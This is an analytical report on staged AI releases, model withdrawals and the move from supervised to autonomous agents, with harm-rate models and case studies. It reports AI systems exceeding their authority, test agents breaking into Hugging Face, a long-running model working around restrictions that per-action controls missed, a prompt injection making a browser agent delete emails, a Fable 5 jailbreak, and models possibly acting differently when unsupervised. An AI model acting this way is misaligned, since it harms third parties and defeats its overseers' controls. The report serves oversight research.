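OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to select customers first in September. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes went beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI had reported a similar fault in GPT-5.6 Sol, which it nevertheless released in July. GPT-6.1 Astra may have overstepped more often or more dangerously, or OpenAI may have become stricter over the summer. A rule that each model must behave at least as well as its predecessor would explain the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra if it behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, but Sol would have failed that rule because it behaved worse than GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had published a limit on the rate of unauthorised actions, outsiders could have seen whether it applied the same standard to both models.

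The decision on GPT-6.1 suggests that a developer can decide not to widen access without evidence from a staged release. If the developer learns before release that a model exceeds its authority, it doesn't need customers to confirm the problem.

Google began withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public on 30 September, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal. The restricted phase lasted 13 days, as long as the GPT-5.6 preview. Google had not published a result that would have prolonged it.

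The table compares these phases with earlier ones. A gate counts as published only if the developer stated in advance what result would lead it to widen access.

| Phase | Dates | Length | Users | Stated purpose | Published findings | Published gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smaller models first | February to November 2019 | 9 months | anyone; number unknown | study misuse before releasing larger models | credibility surveys, detector accuracy, little sign of misuse | none known |
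| GPT-3 private beta | June 2020 to November 2021 | 17 months | people from a waiting list; number unknown | limit misuse while learning about uses | kinds of misuse, but no rate | none known |
| DALL·E 2, first phase | April to 18 May 2022 | under 7 weeks | 200 at first; final number unknown | gain confidence in the safety system | under 0.05% of downloaded or shared images flagged | none known |
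| Claude Mythos Preview, until Fable 5 | 7 April to 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks | about 50 organisations, then about 150 more | defend important software | over 10,000 serious flaws; amount of use and misuse unknown | strong enough safeguards, with no measure given |
| GPT-5.6 preview | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | 13 days | about 20 organisations | meet the government's request; test safeguards | red-team results; partners' findings unknown | none known |
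| Gemini 4 Argon, restricted phase | 30 September to 13 October 2026 | 13 days | vetted cybersecurity experts; number unknown | gain confidence; give defenders a head start | a flaw in hospital software; amount of use and misuse unknown | none known |

Of the six rollouts, only the DALL·E 2 preview has a published rate of harm, and it came four years before the three phases from 2026, which involved models that their developers considered far more dangerous. The phases have also become shorter, but six rollouts are too few to establish a trend, and they had very different users and purposes.

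### Commercial pressure on the decision

Delaying a wider release costs the developer money immediately, but most of the harm it prevents may be harm that would have fallen on other people. Suppose another week of preview would cost a company $1 million in lost sales and has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cause $40 million of damage. Waiting would prevent $2 million of damage on average, so it is worth the cost overall. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, waiting would save it just $200,000 on average, and it would be better off financially releasing now.

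Competition adds to the pressure to widen access. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, a week's delay might cost the company $5 million in sales, although customers who buy from the rival are not much worse off. The company can also argue that holding back achieves little when people can get the same abilities elsewhere, as was true of GPT-2's abilities by the end of 2019. That argument is sometimes correct, but every company in a race can make it by pointing to the others.

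On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, OpenAI published prices for all three models and announced that a faster version of Sol would run on Cerebras chips in July. Every announced price and partnership makes it harder to act on a bad result, although companies have to plan these ahead and a launch date can move. OpenAI may also have given up less than usual by starting with a preview, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market at the time. Reviewers compared GPT-5.6 with Fable 5 immediately after the release.

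A minimum exposure and a stopping rule help because the developer sets them before the launch is near. The developer still has an incentive to widen access early, though, and can usually change the rules it wrote. An outside body, such as a government agency, doesn't lose sales by waiting. But if it publishes no criteria, the company can negotiate with it in private, and the public can't tell whether the evidence or the negotiation determined the decision.

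### What guidance and rules ask for

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) includes staged release in its baseline practices for frontier models that stay on the developer's servers. It recommends that developers release the model in limited, experimental settings to study its effects before considering full deployment, and adapt the release to what they learn. It also recommends documenting each step, including the lessons and problems, and having a governance process that sets out how to stage a rollout and when not to release a model at all.

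The guidance covers the record and part of the stopping rule, but it sets no minimum exposure and does not require a developer to state a claim in advance. A two-week preview with 20 partners could therefore satisfy it. It calls this kind of gradual release an emerging and less-explored safeguard, which may explain the lack of detail.

Companies' frontier safety frameworks, their policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks, could supply what is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

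Under the standard they measured the frameworks against, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then pairs each measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, if a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, its safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness. If they don't, the company pauses development or deployment. In a staged rollout, access would widen only when the safeguards have reached the required level in the current phase.

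All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would accept, and often used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most avoided firm commitments to important steps such as pausing, using phrases like "may consider", and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry. The scores are for written commitments, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. Some companies have since revised their frameworks.

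Companies could close some of the gaps without new research, for example by naming who makes the decision, although choosing an acceptable rate of unauthorised actions probably does require research. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. It would score 75 per cent on governance, which includes who decides and who checks the decision.

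Legislators have begun to rely on these frameworks. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A Californian law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Such a law gives a company a reason to keep its conditions for widening access vague. If OpenAI had promised in its framework not to release a model while outside experts could still find a universal jailbreak within hours, the release of GPT-5.6 might have broken that promise, but a promise of sufficient safeguards is much harder to break.

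## Whether a release can be withdrawn

A developer that widens access too early can still limit the damage if it notices the mistake and can withdraw the system. For example, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025, four days after it started rolling out a sycophantic update.

Starting with few users limits harm only if each failure does limited damage and the developer can stop the release. If one of 100 preview users gets a model's help to break into a power company, the harm depends on how many homes the company supplies, not on the size of the preview. If another user publishes a copy of the model, people outside the preview can use it and the developer can no longer withdraw it.

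### Harm before withdrawal

A simple model adds up the harm that a faulty release does:

total harm = harm rate × uses per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to withdraw) + harm that continues afterwards

Suppose a coding agent destroys a file once in 10,000 sessions, and customers in a preview run 20,000 sessions a day, so they lose two files a day. If they report one loss in five, the developer will first hear of the problem after five losses on average, which takes two and a half days. The developer then needs half a day to decide what to do and return everyone to the previous version. Customers lose six files in total before the rollback ends the losses.

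After a wide release, with 2 million sessions a day, the first report would arrive after about 36 minutes, but another 100 files would be lost during the same half-day for deciding and withdrawing. Doing both in an hour would save about one file in the preview and 92 after the wide release. A preview is a good time to practise a rollback because a slow rollback does little damage then.

Now suppose that once in 10,000 sessions the agent writes a program with a serious security flaw. Nobody notices for 60 days, and the developer withdraws the agent a day later. By then customers are running 122 flawed programs. If attackers break into one in 1,000 of these programs each day, and customers take another 100 days to replace them, about four break-ins will happen before the withdrawal and about a dozen after it.

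Even an instant rollback would have prevented only two of the 122 flawed programs. The developer can do more by warning the programs' owners, but to find them it needs records of what the agent wrote. If it keeps those records for 30 days, the period Anthropic set for customer data from Fable 5, it can trace only about half of the programs.

### What remains after a system is switched off

After a developer withdraws a system, some people may still have a copy of it. Others may remember dangerous things they learned from it, find it hard to manage without it, or have to deal with what it did.

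#### Copies

A developer can no longer cut users off once they have a model's weights on their own computers. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted the weights publicly online. Meta could refuse new applicants and ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies people had already made. In the model above, the time to withdraw was then infinite, and Meta no longer controlled the number of uses per day.

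In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) give the most detailed proposal for withdrawing AI models. They leave out openly published models because they consider the restrictions they discuss largely unenforceable once a model is open. They also advise developers to be careful about partners who hold the weights, as LLaMA's approved researchers did.

Users of a hosted model can sometimes make a partial copy of it by distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* mentions this as a risk if the Chinese government had gained access to Mythos. Cutting off a user's access does not affect a copy they have already made.

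#### Outputs and actions

Rolling back a release does not restore a file the system destroyed or recall an email it sent. This matters more for agents, which act on other people's systems, and the people affected may not be users.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

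The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. Even an immediate shutdown would have come too late, because the attack had ended a week earlier. The attack also happened during a test, not a release, so a cap on the number of customers could not have protected Hugging Face. Limits on how many people may use a system reduce harm only when the harm comes from their use.

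#### Knowledge

Someone who has learned from a model how to exploit a software flaw still knows how after losing access. The developer can make that knowledge less valuable by helping to repair the flaw, but this takes time and depends on other people. People also keep useful knowledge, so members of Project Glasswing could still repair the flaws they had already found with Mythos Preview.

#### Dependence

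People arrange their work, and sometimes their emotional lives, around a system they expect to keep. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model list. Many users protested, including some who felt they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over users' objections.

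In both cases, OpenAI was replacing an old product, not responding to an emergency. But it would have met the same resistance if it had discovered a serious fault, and users who loved the model might not have believed the explanation. The protests don't show how many people were attached to GPT-4o or how badly they were affected. Kirk and colleagues measured people's distress at parting from a chatbot, which gives some idea of the effect.

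O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence on a model to grow as more people use it and as they use it for more sensitive work. They contrast this with two early withdrawals, made before many people had come to rely on the systems. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. By this reasoning, a developer should look hardest for reasons to withdraw a system in its first days, when withdrawal disrupts users least.

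### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 had also been public for only three days when it went offline, but many more people were using it.

On the night of Thursday 11 June 2026, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

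Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received an order under export control rules that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. By about 10 p.m., less than five hours later, hundreds of millions of people had lost access to Fable 5. The argument over whether to withdraw it had taken most of the day.

Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A developer can restrict access for some users and not others only if it already knows who its users are.

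Anthropic had older models that could take over some of the work. According to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, new sessions went to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, but sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. Software that customers had built to call Fable 5 also stopped getting answers until the customers chose another model.

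#### The cost to users

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. French politicians concluded that a country without its own AI could be "unplugged".

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision. They argued that the decision had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. These complaints come from opponents of the order and don't measure how much work users lost.

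The suspension also interrupted the collection of evidence. Camille Stewart Gloster, who runs a security consultancy, said many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find flaws and test their defences. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a report of her view that the halt would cut this work short. A developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons can no longer learn from how the model behaves in use, so the developer has to rely on tests to check whether a repair has worked.

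#### The dispute over the reason

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Officials and reporters later offered several explanations, each of which implies a different condition for letting the models return.

| Reported reason | What would resolve it |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards | a safeguard that blocks their technique |
| a group linked to China may have gained access | better control over who can use the models |
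| the government's own systems were not yet secure enough | time to strengthen them |
| Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously | commitments about how it will respond to the next one |

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's fullest public account. According to Nolan, Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. One official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps in a few weeks (Axios, 2026, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*).

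Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get from other models. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company and is apparently the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, agreed. By her account, which thezvi quotes, Fable 5 refused to review some flawed code for security problems but repaired it when the researchers asked it to. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the result into scripts that tested the repairs. She considered this ordinary defensive work.

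The evidence for the other explanations is weaker. Nolan notes that it was unclear why the government suspected a group linked to China, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

If Moussouris is right, the report did not justify recalling the model. But officials had to decide quickly, and they may have had information that she did not. Thezvi, who called the jailbreak fake, still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, and that the government needs the power to demand this when it has a good reason. Users lost access for more than two weeks under an order that set no condition for ending it. A short pause for both sides to examine the report would have interrupted access for a few days.

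#### How access returned

The models came back in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that this group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, and compares the step to Anthropic's own limited preview. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, about 18 days after it became unavailable.

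By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique and had promised to work more closely with the government. The promises seem to have mattered a good deal. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the letter lifting the controls cites Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with officials on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department had also reassessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. It kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

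The product was slightly different when users got it back. Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The three days of public access in June came before the new classifier, so they give some evidence about the model itself but none about how the classifier works in public use.

### Planning a withdrawal in advance

Much of what went wrong in June was foreseeable. Three years earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had proposed that developers prepare a range of "deployment corrections", so that they would have options between leaving a model alone and switching it off. The table lists their categories, but the only example taken from them is the one for limits on the amount of use.

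| Correction | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| limits on users | blocks some people, or keeps access only for an approved list | Mythos 5 returns to selected US organisations first |
| limits on the amount of use | caps requests, users or applications | a company restores an hourly cap after agents misuse its model |
| limits on features | filters answers, shortens conversations or removes tools | Microsoft restricts Bing's chatbot to five turns |
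| limits on purposes | bans certain uses | OpenAI bans adult content made with GPT-3 |
| shutdown | takes the model off the market | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 |

In the hypothetical case of the hourly cap, a company lets customers send its model more requests per hour after a long period of safe use. Agents that used to stall several minutes into each hour now work well, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the cap for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. The company had loosened only one restriction, but its safety record came from a time when nobody could run such agents for long.

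In a second hypothetical case, a company considers keeping approved customers online during a shutdown but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Exempting some customers reduces the harm of a shutdown but also gives attackers a reason to target them.

O'Brien and colleagues borrow their procedure from cybersecurity. Before anything goes wrong, the developer decides what would trigger a correction, who can order it and what customers will use in the meantime. It also writes the possibility of a correction into its contracts. It then monitors the model and, if necessary, carries out the correction and tells customers and regulators. Before restoring service, it looks for the cause and checks the repair. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some corrections should start automatically, because a failure can spread before people have time to meet, while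 others need human judgement, because no threshold will catch every problem.

Anthropic's plans after the Fable 5 suspension would supply part of such a procedure. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a way to score how serious a jailbreak is. Under the draft, the score depends on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first of these. With a shared score, the company and the government might have argued about something more specific than whether Anthropic was being serious.

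Anthropic also promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day and to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. The outline it published in June did not include a score at which it would withdraw a model.

### When withdrawal does more harm than the fault

The main objection to fast withdrawal is that people may be worse off with no system than with a faulty one. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic damage in some industries.

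Suppose a group of hospitals uses a model to pick out urgent messages from the 50,000 that patients send each day. A fault makes the model mishandle one message in 2,000, or 25 a day. If the developer shuts it down without warning, staff have to sort the messages by hand and, in the rush, mishandle one in 500, or 100 a day. If the hospitals can switch to an older model that mishandles one in 5,000, the number falls to 10. The developer should withdraw the faulty model if the older one is ready, but leave it running for the moment if staff would otherwise have to sort the messages by hand in a rush.

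The hospitals can find out which situation they are in by practising the switch. During the preview, the developer could move one hospital to the older model for an hour, with the hospital's agreement, and count the errors. The developer would also learn how long the switch takes, which is one of the numbers in the harm model. An untested fallback may lack a feature that the hospital's software needs.

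A fallback works less well for users who are attached to the withdrawn model. Someone who misses GPT-4o's manner does not want a different model that answers the same questions. The developer can give these users notice when it retires a model for ordinary reasons, but in an emergency it may have to accept that some of them will be distressed. Preventing this attachment early is easier, for example by telling people in a preview that the model may change or disappear.

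Sudden withdrawals could also make companies less willing to look for problems. O'Brien and colleagues think regulators or industry standards may have to offset the commercial cost of pulling a model. But Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the government's Fable 5 order could discourage AI companies from being open with it about their models. If companies expect that reporting a minor bypass will get a model banned, they will report fewer bypasses, and serious ones will take longer to reach anyone who can act on them.

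## From supervised use to greater autonomy

An approval prompt lets a user stop a harmful action before it happens. But a record of harm doesn't include the actions users refused, so months of safe supervised use may reflect careful users rather than a safe agent. The developer has to find out which explanation is right before letting the agent work without approval.

### How review hides errors

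Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 1 per cent of its actions, and reviewers stop 95 per cent of those errors. In 100,000 actions, the agent makes 1,000 errors. Reviewers stop 950 and the other 50 do harm, so the observed harm rate is 0.05 per cent. If the developer removes the review, all 1,000 errors do harm and the rate rises twentyfold to 1 per cent, although the agent has not changed.

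If e is the agent's error rate and s is the share of errors that reviewers stop, then:

harm rate under review = e × (1 − s)

Removing the review therefore multiplies the harm by 1/(1 − s).

| Share of errors stopped | Harm rate under review, if 1% of actions are errors | Increase when review ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95% | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2 times |
| 89% | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 95% | 0.05% | 20 times |
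| 99% | 0.01% | 100 times |

The better the reviewers are, the less a low harm rate tells the developer about the agent working alone.

To recover the error rate, the developer needs a log of every action the agent proposed and how the reviewer responded, including any commands the reviewer rewrote. Somebody also has to judge which of the stopped actions would have done harm. If the reviewers in the example also refused 2,000 harmless actions, the log would contain 2,950 refusals, and the developer would have to identify the 950 harmful ones. Adding the 50 errors that the reviewers missed would then give a rate of 1,000 in 100,000.

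Salako and Muhammad describe a log entry for a car's safety monitor that would support this. It records the software version, the inputs, the driving conditions, and whether the correct decision is known from what happened next or only from a reconstruction. They also want the correct decision to be determined independently of the monitor's score. For an agent, this means that the reviewer who refused an action should not also decide whether the refusal was justified.

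A developer that has kept no record of refusals can plant harmful requests to estimate s, the share that reviewers stop, and then divide the observed harm rate by 1 − s to estimate the rate without review. This estimate is imprecise when reviewers stop most harmful requests. If they stop 190 of 200 planted requests, the true share could plausibly be from 91 to 97 per cent, so removing review could multiply the harm by 11 to 37.

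### How much reviewers actually stop

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's study of how often people stop dangerous commands from Claude Code, its coding agent. In a test environment, 1,053 paid professional testers approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, one request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

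The study also tested auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 of the 1,053 commands, or just under 90 per cent.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers may have been careless because none of the code was theirs, but they also knew that somebody was evaluating them. Real users approve 97 per cent of requests, which is consistent with inattention but doesn't prove it, since most requests are probably harmless.

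Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and would change if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

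If reviewers really stop only 13.6 per cent of errors, removing them makes harm about 1.16 times as common. A record from inattentive reviewers is therefore close to one of unsupervised use, though nearly all of the agent's errors have been reaching users. A preview also includes careful users, however. If half of the users stop 95 per cent of errors and half stop 5 per cent, ending review doubles the average harm but multiplies it by twenty for the careful half.

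Replacing careful human review with a classifier can reduce safety. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it excludes errors that everyone overlooked. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of important infrastructure.

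### What else changes when review ends

The calculation so far assumes that the agent does the same work with and without review. In practice, people stop approving each step because they want the agent to do longer and harder tasks.

If an AI system makes errors in 1 per cent of its actions, a task of 20 actions has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one error. If reviewers stop 95 per cent of errors, the chance that the task does harm is only about 1 per cent. If the developer then ends review and lets tasks grow to 200 actions, that chance rises to 87 per cent.

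One error can also lead to more. Suppose an agent mistakes a company's live database for a test copy. A reviewer who notices the first command can redirect the rest to the test copy. Without a reviewer, the agent may make fifty more changes to the live database, each of them sensible for a test copy. An error rate measured under review may therefore underestimate the rate for an agent working alone, because reviewers correct early mistakes before the agent can build on them.

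More permissions give an agent new ways to do harm. An agent that can only edit files can't send a customer list to the wrong address, so its record contains no evidence about how often it would if it could. Mistakes also go unnoticed for longer when an agent runs overnight.

The remaining reviewers may become less effective, like safety drivers who come to trust an improving car. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a safety system's chance of success depends on which problems the main software creates for it. An improved agent may stop making obvious mistakes and leave reviewers only subtle ones. The developer then can't use the share of errors reviewers stopped last year to interpret this year's record.

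A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is supervising it. It could propose only acceptable actions while a person approves each step, then take unacceptable ones once approval is no longer required. The error rate in even a perfect log of proposed and refused actions would then be too low for unsupervised use, and a longer supervised phase would not correct it. Developers can't rule this out, because models already show signs of recognising tests, but a model that recognises an artificial test will not necessarily change its behaviour when a real user stops supervising it. A developer could look for a difference by removing the approval prompts from randomly chosen sessions in an isolated copy of the working environment, although the results could still be misleading if the model recognised the copy.

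### Carrying a record into new conditions

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) presents a theorem for giving partial weight to an old record in new conditions. Developers often treat such a record as either fully valid or worthless. The theorem uses the same conservative approach as the confidence horizon.

One example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. For each season, the assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 scenarios, where a scenario is a short sequence of events on the road. The assessor is also 90 per cent confident that the car is no more likely to fail in a summer scenario than in a winter one. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving,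 which supports this belief. The aim is to show that the car fails in no more than one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

With these figures, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 failure-free summer scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less.

The old record counts for so little because of the 10 per cent doubt about whether summer is worse. A car could be flawless in winter and still fail too often in summer, and no amount of winter driving would expose it. The effect of the doubt follows from the theorem's conditions. Let θ be the confidence that the car meets its strict target ε in each season, p the failure rate in the claim, and v the probability that the new conditions are worse. After n failure-free scenarios in the old conditions, the lowest possible odds that the car satisfies the claim in the new ones are:

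(θ − v)(1 − ε)ⁿ / [v + (1 − θ − v)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This holds when v is at most 1 − θ. The standalone v in the denominator represents the car that is flawless in winter, and this term does not shrink as n grows.

| Confidence that the new conditions are no worse | New scenarios that 1,000 old ones replace |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 |
| 95% | about 530 |
| 90% | about 160 |
| 87% | none |

At 90 per cent, this direct calculation gives about 160 instead of the published 120, but both are small fractions of 1,000, and a slightly weaker belief makes the old record useless.

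When an agent is given greater autonomy, the developer usually cannot assume that harm will stay as rare as it was under supervision. If reviewers have been stopping errors, the developer has good reason to expect more harm without them. It can partly avoid this problem by counting the harmful actions the agent proposed instead of the harm it did. The developer then has to believe only that the agent will propose harmful actions no more often when it works alone. That is plausible for the same short tasks with the same permissions, but much less so if the tasks become longer or the agent gains new tools.

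A developer that replaces its reviewers with something better might defend the original belief, and Anthropic's comparison of 89 per cent with 13.6 per cent is evidence for such a defence. But adding a classifier changes the system as well as the conditions, and the theorem assumes the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes such as software updates to future work.

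### How users extend autonomy themselves

An agent can become more autonomous during a rollout phase even if the developer keeps its permissions fixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this with two sets of data. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' agents, which use Claude through its API, but could not group these calls into sessions. A tool call is a single step in which an agent uses a tool, for example to run code or send a message. An AI model classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

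People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

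That may be right, but an interruption helps only if the user is watching and the harm takes more than a moment to happen. Users also interrupted for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the agent's slowness. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually keen, so they may have trusted the agent more from the start.

The agent's longest stretches of work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was gradual and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users were changing how they used the agent. A developer that looked only at the typical turn would have missed the change.

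In the API sample, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The first figure is probably too high, because the classifier sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. A person appeared to be involved in 67 per cent of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent for the simplest. The agents therefore had the least supervision on the most complex tasks, where there is also likely to be the least evidence from supervised use.

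Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. Its later finding that testers missed most of the dangerous commands supports that view. But if supervision varies by user, a developer has to record how much each session received, because the sessions counted as supervised could include many that nobody was watching.

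### A browser agent with 1,000 users

Anthropic also tested a product whose main danger was the agent's freedom to act. PPC Land reports that on 26 August 2025 the company gave 1,000 Max plan subscribers a Chrome extension that lets Claude click, type and fill in forms in the browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* says the company wanted to learn how people browse in practice, what attacks they encounter and which protections work.

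The main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for the agent to follow. In one test, Claude followed a fake security message and deleted a user's emails without asking. Users controlled which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before it published, bought or shared anything sensitive. In an experimental autonomous mode, Claude asked less often.

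Anthropic ran all its attack tests in autonomous mode, using 123 test cases based on 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. These results are better evidence about greater autonomy than a pilot in which users confirm risky steps, because no user was there to stop attacks the model failed to resist.

The pilot could hardly have measured the success rate of attacks. Anthropic chose trusted testers, told them to start with familiar sites and advised against financial, legal and medical ones. Suppose the testers gave the agent 2 million tasks, and one in 100,000 met an attack. At a success rate of 11.2 per cent, about two of the 20 attacks would have succeeded, or fewer if users refused to confirm some of the agent's actions.

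When Anthropic later opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan, it attributed the decision partly to better resistance to such attacks. An automated attacker that tried many techniques had succeeded 7.6 to 11.1 per cent of the time against the old safeguards, depending on the model, and 1.4 to 2.4 per cent of the time against the new ones. Anthropic warned that even a 1 per cent success rate was a meaningful risk. In its announcement, Anthropic did not report how many tasks, attacks or incidents occurred during the pilot. The pilot may have supplied examples for training the safeguards, but the evidence Anthropic published for widening access came from tests.

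### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI found that its safety checks for less autonomous models did not cover a more autonomous one. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company first gave to a limited number of its own staff. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI's tests before this internal release had not revealed the behaviour.

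The existing controls checked one action at a time, so over a long session every step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that tracks the entire session and can pause it until the user reviews what the model is doing.

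OpenAI then replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

Starting with limited, monitored use clearly helped, because OpenAI found the problem while it could still withdraw the model from everyone who had it. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so their success when the incidents were replayed is little evidence that they would stop new kinds of failure. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of users, sessions or failures, so outsiders can't tell how much the model was used during the quiet weeks.

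### From safety drivers to driverless cars

Self-driving car companies faced the same problem when they removed the safety driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving in the area where the company's cars could also run driverless. Waymo counted every actual contact with another road user or object. Whenever a safety driver took over, it also simulated what would have happened otherwise and counted any contact in the simulation. This corresponds to judging which refused actions would have done harm.

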